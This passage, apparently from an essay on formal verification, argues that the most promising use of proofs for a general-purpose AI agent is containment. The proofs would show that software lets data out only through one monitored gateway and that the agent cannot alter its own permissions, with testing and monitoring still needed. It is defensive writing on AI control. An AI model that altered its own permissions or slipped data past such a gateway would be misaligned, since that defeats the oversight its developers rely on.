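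Containment is the most promising use of such a guarantee for a general-purpose agent. Developers could prove that the software around the agent lets data out only through one monitored gateway, and that the agent cannot change its own permissions. Both properties are precise and concern ordinary code, so the size of the neural network does not matter. The proof would still assume that the hardware works as specified. The safety case would also need evidence about what the agent sends through the gateway and what people do with it. For now, that evidence has to come from testing and monitoring.
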